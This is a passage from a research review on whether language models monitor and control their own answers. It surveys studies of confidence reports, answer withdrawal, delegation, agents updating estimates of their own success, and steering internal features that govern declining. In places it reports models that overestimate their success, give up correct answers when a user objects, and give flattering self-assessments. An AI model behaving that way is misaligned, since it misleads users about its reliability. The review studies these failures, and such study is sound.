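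Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the questions, answers and results of eight models. It distinguished right from wrong answers by Llama3-70B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B better than each model's own P(True) did, with areas under the curve of 0.849, 0.876 and 0.877. Its training data included nothing from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are right.

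That conclusion is well supported for judging finished answers, but the results from questions alone are consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. The areas for Qwen and Llama add up to 1.510 when each model predicts itself and 1.485 when each predicts the other. Comparing the sums cancels out any general superiority of one predictor and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013 per model. The same calculation for Kadavath and colleagues' pair also gives about 0.013. Without margins of error, neither figure shows that the advantage is real, but one this small would be easy to miss.

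Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict its success from its own activations as it read the question, and other probes to do so from another model's activations. On full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions, so an outside model's signs of its own success would usually predict the target's success too.

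Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other models' activations did on factual questions, but not on maths questions. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the networks' early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal from retrieving a particular fact.

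The advantage is real but very small. In a version of the test that added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B's own probes beat the best outside probes on trivia by 0.034. Ashuach and colleagues report that this closed 6.8 per cent of the gap between the outside probes and a perfect score, so the outside probes scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, both too low to be much use for deciding which answers to trust.

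The choice of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. The outside model's success on these questions is always the opposite of the target's, so any sign of its own success would lead a probe to the wrong prediction about the target if read as a sign of the target's success. Some of the measured advantage may come from this handicap, but probably not all of it, because no advantage appeared on the maths questions, which imposed the same handicap.

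These models do poorly compared with people. Human Targets predicted their own success better than Judges did, but on full sets of questions the models mostly showed no such advantage. On factual questions, some of the information that predicts success is specific to the particular model, but most of it is available to other models. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power on factual questions remained, so familiarity with the topic accounts for a good deal of it.

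### Predicting behaviour instead of success

Asking a model to predict its own success may be the wrong test for privileged access, because success depends on the facts as well as on the model. Such access might be easier to find by asking the model to predict its own behavior, which depends only on the model and its input.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that these models predicted their own choices in hypothetical situations better than other models could. According to Ashuach and colleagues, this advantage was often confined to simple settings and did not reliably extend to unfamiliar tasks. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested whether models can access their own knowledge of language and, according to Liu and colleagues, reached a negative conclusion.

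*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies Binder's approach to explanations. A model explains its behaviour, and a second model uses the explanation to predict what the first will do. For comparison, the second model also uses explanations from outside models that have seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. A model's own explanations were more useful for prediction in every family of models tested, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and access to that text might have given them an advantage. The Gemma 3 models do not write out their reasoning first, but their own explanations were also more useful.

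This is better evidence of privileged access than the work on success, but privileged access isn't the same as monitoring. A model's explanations and behaviour are products of the same training, so they could match even if no information passed from the process that acts to the process that explains. Similarly, two people who learned chess from the same teacher may predict each other's moves well without access to each other's thoughts. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the process that acts, without changing the training or the input, and check whether the explanation changed too.

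### Which conditions a good report supports

A good confidence report is better evidence for monitoring than for the framework's other conditions. Language models' reports carry usable information about whether an answer is right, and for factual questions a little of that information is specific to the model. This is consistent with information flowing from the answering process to the report, but most of the reports' accuracy could come from the question or the text of the answer.

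None of the three methods establishes two levels. The probability of an answer letter comes from the computation that chose the letter. P(True) involves a separate step, but in that step the model judges a claim about the world rather than the process that produced the claim. A probe is separate from the answering process, but researchers built it, and the model would answer the same way without it. Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not form second-order evaluations of themselves unless prompted or designed to. Researchers also cannot check for asymmetry until they have identified two levels.

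In these experiments, the model monitors its answers but does not control them, like the spy in Nelson and Narens's example. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy rose substantially, but the researchers did the selecting, and the model had produced the same answers either way.

P(IK) comes closest to a self-model because it was trained on the model's own record of right and wrong answers, and it rises when the prompt contains the information the model needs. But the rule that links the activations to the estimate is fixed after training, and every change in the estimate during the experiments came from a change in the text. An estimate of how easy the question is, given the information in the prompt, would have changed in the same way.

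The two levels would also have to work at the same time. The model estimates P(IK) before it answers and P(True) afterwards, so neither estimate is made while it is answering. Kadavath and colleagues could read P(IK) at any token, but they trained it only at the end of the question.

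## Whether language models withdraw their wrong answers

If a model gives an answer despite a stated confidence of 40 per cent, that figure may have had no effect on what the model did. One way to test for an effect is to let the model withdraw answers. Psychologists first used this test on people and measured two things that the best-known version for machines mostly does not separate.

### Volunteering and withholding

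Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, had in mind witnesses, who can say "I don't remember" instead of guessing. In their account, which is close to Nelson and Narens's, a person volunteers an answer if the person's estimate of its chance of being right reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes.

In their first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could leave blanks. Some students gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others gained one for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. With equal stakes, an answer is worth volunteering if its chance of being right is above 0.5. When a wrong answer loses ten shekels, the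 chance has to be above 10/11, or about 0.91.

Students taking the recall version got 47 per cent right when they had to answer every question. When they could leave blanks, 76 per cent of the answers they volunteered were right under the small penalty and 88 per cent under the large one. Their earlier ratings predicted whether they would volunteer an answer (gamma = 0.97) better than whether the answer was right (gamma = 0.87). Across the recall and multiple-choice versions, the thresholds that best fitted the students' choices averaged 0.61 under the small penalty and 0.84 under the large one.

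The choice to hand in or withhold an answer tests control better than a rating does, because a person can rate an answer as doubtful and hand it in anyway. But the choice alone doesn't show how confident the person was, since a student may hand in a wrong answer out of misplaced confidence or because errors carry little penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith could tell these explanations apart because they had collected confidence ratings first.

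Their second experiment included deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people believe is Sydney. On these questions the students' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right (gamma 0.26, compared with 0.90 on ordinary questions). Yet they relied on it almost as heavily when deciding which answers to volunteer (gamma 0.88, compared with 0.95). Their control was working, but it was acting on inaccurate confidence judgments, so someone who saw only the wrong answers they handed in could easily have blamed control.

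Koriat and Goldsmith varied the stakes and the questions, but they never manipulated a student's confidence in a particular answer. Their evidence for control is therefore strong, but it does not come from a direct intervention on confidence.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Jon-Paul Cacioli's April 2026 preprint, adapts the method to language models. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, which cover learning, metacognition, social reasoning, attention, executive function and asking for help. In one item, the model must say whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After answering each item, the model must choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that the answer is right. Twenty models answered every item once.

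The main measure is the withdraw delta:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

If a model withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%), its delta is 50 percentage points. A model that keeps or withdraws all its answers has a delta of zero, and one that chooses at random has a delta close to zero.

Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles.

| Profile | Criterion | Models |
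|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Think |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Delta of at least 15 points | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 12B and three Qwen models |

The other six models did not fit any profile overall. GLM-5, with a delta of 14.6, missed the third profile by less than half a point. The cut-offs are conventions, and moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

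Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta over the first five tasks, at 39.4 points, but that average depends heavily on two answers. On the executive-function task, Sonnet got 97.7 per cent of 88 items right, so it made two errors, and it must have withdrawn both to get its delta of 93.0. If it had kept one, its delta on that task would have dropped to 43 and its average to about 29, moving it from first place to fourth. Each model saw each item only once, so nobody knows how often Sonnet would withdraw both answers again.

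DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers on each of the first five tasks. On four of them it had answered every item correctly, so all the answers it withdrew were right, and its delta is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare. Cacioli suggests that R1's long written reasoning raises enough doubt to make it withdraw on principle, but Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and kept nearly all its answers. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that on 37 per cent of the items R1 got right, it withdrew its answer while betting that the answer was correct. Its withdrawals are therefore hard to read as low confidence.

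In the help-seeking task, a model chooses before answering whether to answer without help, take a hint or decline. A right answer without help earns one point, an answer with a hint earns half a point, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet answered directly on 98.6 per cent of the 72 items, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* describes it as a model that monitors its answers but does not regulate its approach beforehand. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation, which is that hints would rarely have improved Sonnet's score. A hint is worth taking only if the chance of answering correctly without it is below one half. Sonnet's score of 0.910 is what 65 right answers, six wrong ones and one hint would produce, and taking hints on exactly those six wrong answers would have added at most three points. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the preprint credits with both monitoring and regulating, took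 hints on 13.9 per cent of the items and scored 0.803.

Across the 20 models, the withdraw delta and the rate of answering directly correlated at only 0.17. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be moderately negative or fairly strongly positive. Cacioli acknowledges that the correlation doesn't establish independence, and relies more on individual models such as Sonnet. But the two measures also differ in kind, because the delta depends on whether a model withdraws the right items, while the rate depends only on how often it answers directly. Answering directly may be the best policy for a model that is usually right.

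### Two models that keep every answer

The preprint describes blanket confidence as "consistent with monitoring without control". On this reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro has information about which of its answers are wrong but doesn't act on it. Its choices alone can't show that it has this information.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A has an internal signal that is 95 per cent for each right answer and 20 per cent for each wrong one, but the signal has no effect on whether the model keeps an answer. Model B's signal is 80 per cent for every answer, and it keeps any answer above 50 per cent. Both models keep all 100 answers, and both have a delta of zero. Model A has monitoring information but does not use it for control, while Model B has a working control rule but no signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

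Koriat and Goldsmith simulated someone much like Model B, who was certain of every answer and right half the time. This person answered every question, so the option to leave blanks made no difference to their accuracy. There is evidence that language models can be in a similar position. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the confidence models stated while reasoning did not reflect their errors. The same models could repair an error once researchers inserted words that marked the step as uncertain.

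One way to tell the two models apart is to vary the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows how many of its 100 answers each kind of model would keep if a right answer earned one point and a withdrawn answer earned nothing.

| Model | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: informative signal, no effect on choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: flat signal, choices follow it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
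| Informative signal, choices follow it | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Flat signal, no effect on choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a model with good monitoring and good control keeps all its answers. The battery comes close to this condition because it records the keep-or-withdraw choices separately from the score. Always choosing "keep" could therefore be a sensible response to a question without stakes.

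Varying the stakes still doesn't distinguish Model A from a model with no useful signal and no control. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the signal separately, preferably before the model has the option to withdraw, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their ratings. The battery's metacognition task does include a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well on it, but a model that is usually right and always very confident would probably score well too.

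Cacioli's reanalysis weakens the original reading further. It screens for models whose choices contain no information about individual items. An artificial policy of always keeping and always betting fails the screen, and so does Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose choices correlated with correctness at −0.001. Cacioli argues that the data in such cases are uninformative, whatever produced them, and makes no claim about a hidden signal. That seems the safer conclusion, but it does not apply to every model with the profile. Three of the five pass the screen, and because 14 of the 16 models that passed had significant positive correlations, at least one of these three must have made its rare withdrawals mostly on wrong answers.

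Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made the measurement that the battery lacks. They first had models answer 1,000 four-option questions with no way to decline, and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted when it would decline far better than the difficulty of the question did. In a further phase, they told the models to decline below a stated confidence and varied that threshold. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its earlier confidence. (They also altered confidence inside one model, which bears on the causes of declining.)

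A model can use its confidence to decide when to decline and still be poor at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6 per cent of them and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Assuming the option to decline did not otherwise change its answers, it withheld about 63 per cent of its wrong answers and 53 per cent of its right ones, a difference of only 10 points.

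These experiments also show that a model able to decline questions can easily seem to always keep its answers because of how its instructions are worded. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined less than 5 per cent of the time at every threshold below 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80 per cent of the questions when told to answer only if it was 100 per cent confident. However, they left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4 per cent of the time, so their results provide little evidence about the models that most resemble Cacioli's first profile.

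Even if someone did find an unused signal in such a model, the model would only resemble Nelson and Narens's spy. They included the spy as a contrast, although the battery preprint describes it as a state they "predicted". *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, by Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, also traces monitoring without control to Nelson and Narens, but treats it as a failure. As evidence that language models fail in this way, it cites MIRROR, a study of 16 models whose self-knowledge often failed to carry over to new situations or change with feedback.

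The paper's own criterion for metacognition is closer to the 1990 definition than that label is. An agent meets it only if something monitors the whole run and something intervenes when the run goes wrong. One of the proposed tests is to give the agent an unsolvable task and check whether it detects the failure without prompting. A model that has a signal but doesn't use it would fail the tests. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle leave the testing to future work.

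### Delegating, and answering again

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had already built a separate measurement into a test of choices. Language models learn from human writing about doubt and self-knowledge, so they can produce convincing statements about their own minds without drawing on any internal state. Ackerman therefore borrowed from animal research, which examines how a subject acts on its uncertainty.

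In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions and whether a fictional teammate answered each one correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Ackerman had given each model these new questions earlier, without the option to delegate. If a model delegates questions it got wrong then, or questions on which it spread its probabilities widely over the options, it may be using an internal signal of confidence.

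A model may also delegate questions because they look hard. Ackerman controlled for topic, length and similar cues, and where possible for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer did not exceed 0.3 for any model on any of four question sets. The correlation between the spread of the probabilities and that decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better. But the surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the internal measures did, and several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them.

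Delegation was a better test than confidence ratings. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their ratings depended more on surface cues than their delegation did. In most cases the ratings were also less closely related to the spread of the probabilities.

Most models gained little from whatever signal they had. A team can beat its better member if each member answers the questions it is more likely to get right, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, gaining 5.4 and 8.6 points on two question sets. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than they should have. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the problem may have been the threshold for answering as much as the monitoring.

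The game's results may have a first-order explanation. In the main version, the model chooses between the answer letters and a letter for delegating. If no answer has a high probability, the model may delegate by default, without assessing its answers. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first decides only whether to answer or delegate. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Some models might also have learned in training which kinds of question they are bad at, and so rely on a fixed estimate rather than on information from the current attempt. Ackerman considers this unlikely to be the full explanation, because models from several companies also succeeded on obscure factual questions.

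The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can identify the answer it would give, not how likely that answer is to be right. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and is asked for a different one. To comply, it has to work out what it would say and then avoid saying it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman ran a control in which the model is told only that its earlier response was lost. If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 50 per cent in the game, the increase is 30 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.375.

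Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. Ackerman checked whether models could have scored well in other ways, such as by picking at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these could explain. When they changed an answer, they tended to pick the option they had previously ranked second.

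That pattern fits a model that predicts its own answer and suppresses it. It would also appear, without any meta level, if the words "your answer was incorrect" lowered the probability of the most probable option. In either case, the prompt states that the answer was wrong, so the game tests whether a model can move away from an answer when told to, not whether it could have found the error itself.

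## Whether a model updates its estimate of its own ability

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, models were told that an answer was wrong and asked for another. This feedback could also change a model's estimate of how well it will do on the next question. The fifth condition requires this kind of change, because monitoring must update the model's self-model.

Research on language models often fails to distinguish three things. A model may have a fixed estimate of its ability, for instance that it is good at Python. It may have an estimate that varies by question, as most one-off confidence reports do. Or it may revise its estimate in response to its own successes and failures. Only the third counts as updating. A model that reports 90 per cent confidence on easy tasks and 40 per cent on hard ones may discriminate well between them, yet still report the same two figures after a hundred failures.

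### Three failures in four tasks

Suppose a model expects to succeed at 80 per cent of tasks of some kind, and then fails three of the next four. How far its estimate should fall depends on how much evidence lay behind the 80 per cent. If that figure was worth ten earlier tasks, eight of them successes, Bayes' rule gives

(8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 9/14, or about 64 per cent.

The prior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2. A model that doesn't revise its estimate stays at 80 per cent, while one that overreacts might treat the four results as its whole history and drop to 25 per cent.

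Now offer each model another task of the same kind, with a payment of $1 for success.

| Model | Estimate | Accepts if failure costs $1 (needs over 50%) | Accepts if failure costs $2 (needs over 67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian revision | 64% | Yes | No |
| Overreaction | 25% | No | No |

When failure costs $1, the Bayesian and the model that never revises its estimate make the same choice, so their choices alone don't reveal the revision. Researchers have to ask for the estimate as well, or vary the stakes.

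Three failures in these four tasks should lower the model's estimate, unless it was certain of its 80 per cent or knew that the tasks were unusually hard. How far the estimate should fall is more open to argument. If the 80 per cent carried as much weight as a hundred earlier tasks, the new estimate should be 78 per cent. If it carried as much weight as two, the new estimate should be 43 per cent.

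### Nine contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

In their next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine Python tasks, one after another, with $1 for correct code and a $1 penalty for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Everything stayed in the prompt for the next offer. The models couldn't solve half of the tasks. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks,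 and switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances.

GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate fell somewhat. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. But even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was above 50 per cent.

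That last result is less serious than it sounds, because the Bayesian in the example above, after accepting eight contracts and failing four, would still expect to succeed 12/18 of the time, or 67 per cent. GPT-4.1's flat estimate is harder to justify.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the results themselves. The models were instructed to keep past results in mind and told that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence, so the instructions already supplied the direction of the revision. The averages also pool all the sequences, which contain as many easy runs as hard ones, so a model that grew more cautious with every offer, whatever its results, would produce the same falling curve. A better test would compare estimates at the same offer after mostly successes with those after mostly failures.

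Discrimination improved only slightly for most models, but this is weak evidence about whether they revised their estimates of their own ability. Each pattern occurred only once, so past results did not show whether the next task was solvable. A model could improve its discrimination only by learning which kinds of task it tended to fail.

The models' decisions followed their estimates. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues found the cut-off in the estimate that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these cut-offs reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions. The cut-offs also implied that the models were averse to risk, which explains how a modest fall in the estimate could produce a large fall in acceptances. In an invented example, a model's estimates range from 80 to 90 per cent and it accepts any contract above 85. If every estimate fell by five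 points, the model would decline every contract.

This is good evidence that estimates and decisions are correlated, but it doesn't establish that the estimates control the decisions. The model wrote its estimate and then its decision on a single line, so both could have come from the same impression of the task. Nobody altered the estimate to see whether the decision would change.

People may be better than language models at updating their estimates of their own ability. Liu and colleagues report that in experiments by Cash and others, people could adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done, but language models struggled to do so.

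### Estimates during a task

A dynamic self-model should also change during a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of finishing successfully.

For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with a task, contrary to what the researchers expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' estimates did respond to progress at first, rising quickly on tasks that the models went on to solve. But the estimates also rose gradually on tasks that the models went on to fail, and by the late steps they distinguished the two groups of tasks less well than at the start. Models that reasoned at length before acting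 did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift on 100 harder repair tasks. They paused each attempt at three points and asked for an estimate of the chance of success.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
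| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

These estimates changed during the work, and for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini they moved closer to the true success rate. But they fell almost as much when the attempt was going well as when it was going badly. Average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other, and Opus 4.5's fell further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). A model that lowers its estimate over time, regardless of how the work is going, can become better calibrated while tracking only elapsed time. Gemini may be a partial exception, because its area under the curve rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

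The estimates also came from a second copy of the model, which read the record of the attempt but hadn't done the work. The working copy never received these estimates, so in the terms of the 1994 chapter, there was monitoring without control. Using a second copy may partly explain why the two studies disagree, since Barkan's models judged their own work, but the models, tasks and instructions also differed.

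Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train the missing ability in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model worked through simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping, and at each step stated its chance of eventual success. Training rewarded it with 1 − (c − Y)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability. On recorded attempts, the area under the curve rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

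Hathidara then asked what the model had learned, which is the most useful part for the fifth condition. A step can get a suitable estimate because the task is easy, because the attempt is nearly over or because this particular attempt is going well. Only the last reason concerns the model's own current work. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the same recordings, so the overall figures are weak evidence that the model had learned to assess that work. In live runs of the household tasks, the trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. Distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task was harder, although some early signal appeared in the text games.

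The model therefore mostly learned an estimate of its ability that varies by task. Training used the model's own successes and failures to adjust its weights, which then stay fixed while the model works. This resembles a student who finishes a course with a better sense of which subjects are hard for her, but the student in Nelson and Narens's framework also notices when this evening's studying is going slowly.

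A change in behaviour after a failure also isn't enough to show that a model has revised its estimate of its own ability. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made every model more likely to repeat the call exactly. When the models chose their most probable output, they repeated the failed call on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content. The change in behaviour apparently came from copying and involved no estimate of ability.

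### Keeping an answer and giving it up

An experimenter can ask a language model to reconsider a question as if it had never answered, by leaving its answer out of the next prompt. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they just said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

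The main subject, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the experimenters recorded the probability it gave to its choice. A second prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also included advice from another language model with a stated accuracy. This adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or say nothing. When the question and advice are the same, any difference in the model's responses between the two displays must come from seeing its first answer.

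Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when it was visible.

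Kumaran and colleagues compared the revisions with those of an ideal Bayesian. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's actual revisions after disagreement averaged 2.58 times the Bayesian size. A revision that large would take the 80 per cent down to about 37, and the model would switch. Agreement produced revisions only 1.1 times the Bayesian size. The same model was thus too attached to an answer it could see and too easily moved by criticism.

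Plain copying doesn't explain Gemma's attachment to its first answer. In a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the experimenters displayed a wrong answer as if Gemma had given it, and Gemma changed it 74.5 per cent of the time. Stronger evidence is that the attachment disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

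So the model responds differently depending on whose answer it is. But the estimate in these experiments is of a city's latitude, and a model could lower its confidence in one answer without expecting to do worse on the next question. Attachment to their own answers might help explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident in repairs they had made themselves, though nobody seems to have tested that.

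### The same record under another name

A sceptic can reply that none of this requires a self-model. Anyone who reads that a contractor failed three of four jobs will lower their estimate of the contractor's ability. A language model that reads its own results may be making the same ordinary inference about an agent described in its prompt, with "you" in place of the contractor's name.

The reply is a strong argument against counting such revisions as privileged access, since the results come from a testing program and anybody can read them. It is weaker against the fifth condition, because a student who gets back a marked test also learns about her memory from outside, and she can still revise her view of herself. Evidence is still needed that the model's revised estimate is actually about itself and not just worded that way.

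One control keeps the record the same and changes only whose record the prompt says it is. The experimenter asks the model how likely the system with this record is to succeed at the next task. If the estimate falls from 80 to 64 per cent whether the record is presented as the model's own or another system's, ordinary inference explains the revision and the word "you" has no effect. If the estimates differ, the model treats its own record specially, but that could be mere bias, like Gemma's bias towards its own answers. To show more than bias, the estimates under the model's own name would also have to predict its later results better than an outside model could from the same record.

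A stricter test of the reply would use a false record, in which the prompt presents another system's failures as the model's own. A model that relies only on the text should lower its estimate of its own ability as if the record were true, while one that also has information about its own processing should discount the record at least a little.

No published experiment appears to have run this control on a record of successes and failures, though Kumaran and colleagues ran it on a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came close with whole records in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often twelve models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, in different situations. They then showed each model its own rates in some situations and had it predict its rates in others.

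The predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at only 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 received the same records and was told which model it was profiling, its predictions reached 0.28 (95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.19). Models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the useful information is in the record, where any reader can find it. In their other comparisons, however, asking a model about itself instead of about AI agents in general made its predictions more flattering.

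These results favour the sceptic, but they mostly concern habits, and the models saw a table of rates, not a growing run of results that could change their expectations. One of the nine evaluations did measure ability, by subject. In that evaluation, the models' predictions correlated with their results at 0.10, and the outside reader's predictions at 0.19. However, the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so even a perfect self-model could have added very little.

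Rerunning the nine contracts with the names changed would have the same problem. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed, so one model's results on these tasks would match any other's. A fair version would need tasks that only some models can solve. Ashuach and colleagues used such tasks to find their small advantage for a model's own activations.

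## Internal features that decide between answering and declining

A model may never use the information that a probe reads from its activations. To find out, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the model behaves differently. They have done this for the decision to answer or decline a question. Their experiments provide direct evidence of control, which is mostly missing from tests of whether models withdraw their answers.

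### Finding a feature and changing it

As a language model reads a token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many unrelated things. A feature is a pattern across the list that appears when the text has some property, such as mentioning a city. The pattern can be stronger or weaker while the ratios between its numbers stay the same, so researchers also describe a feature as a direction.

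A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that finds such patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of dictionary entries. Training penalises it for errors in the rebuilt list and for every entry it uses. Suppose a list contains only two activations, 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild it as 3 units of (1, 0) plus 4 units of (0, 1). But if the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), 5 units of that pattern alone give the same result, so the penalty favours the single pattern. Researchers then label each pattern after reading passages in which it is strong.

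The label rests on correlation. A feature that is active on obscure names might have no effect on whether the model declines questions about them, because the obscurity could cause both. To test for an effect, researchers keep the prompt the same and add the pattern to the activations or remove it, which they call steering. In the example, adding 5 more units would change the activations from (3, 4) to (6, 8). A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a network, so a good test also tries unrelated patterns at the same strength. (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related use of the technique, planting a concept and asking the model whether it notices.)

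### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features inside language models that separate known names from unknown ones. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of name.

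One of the resulting features is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while its counterpart is active on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

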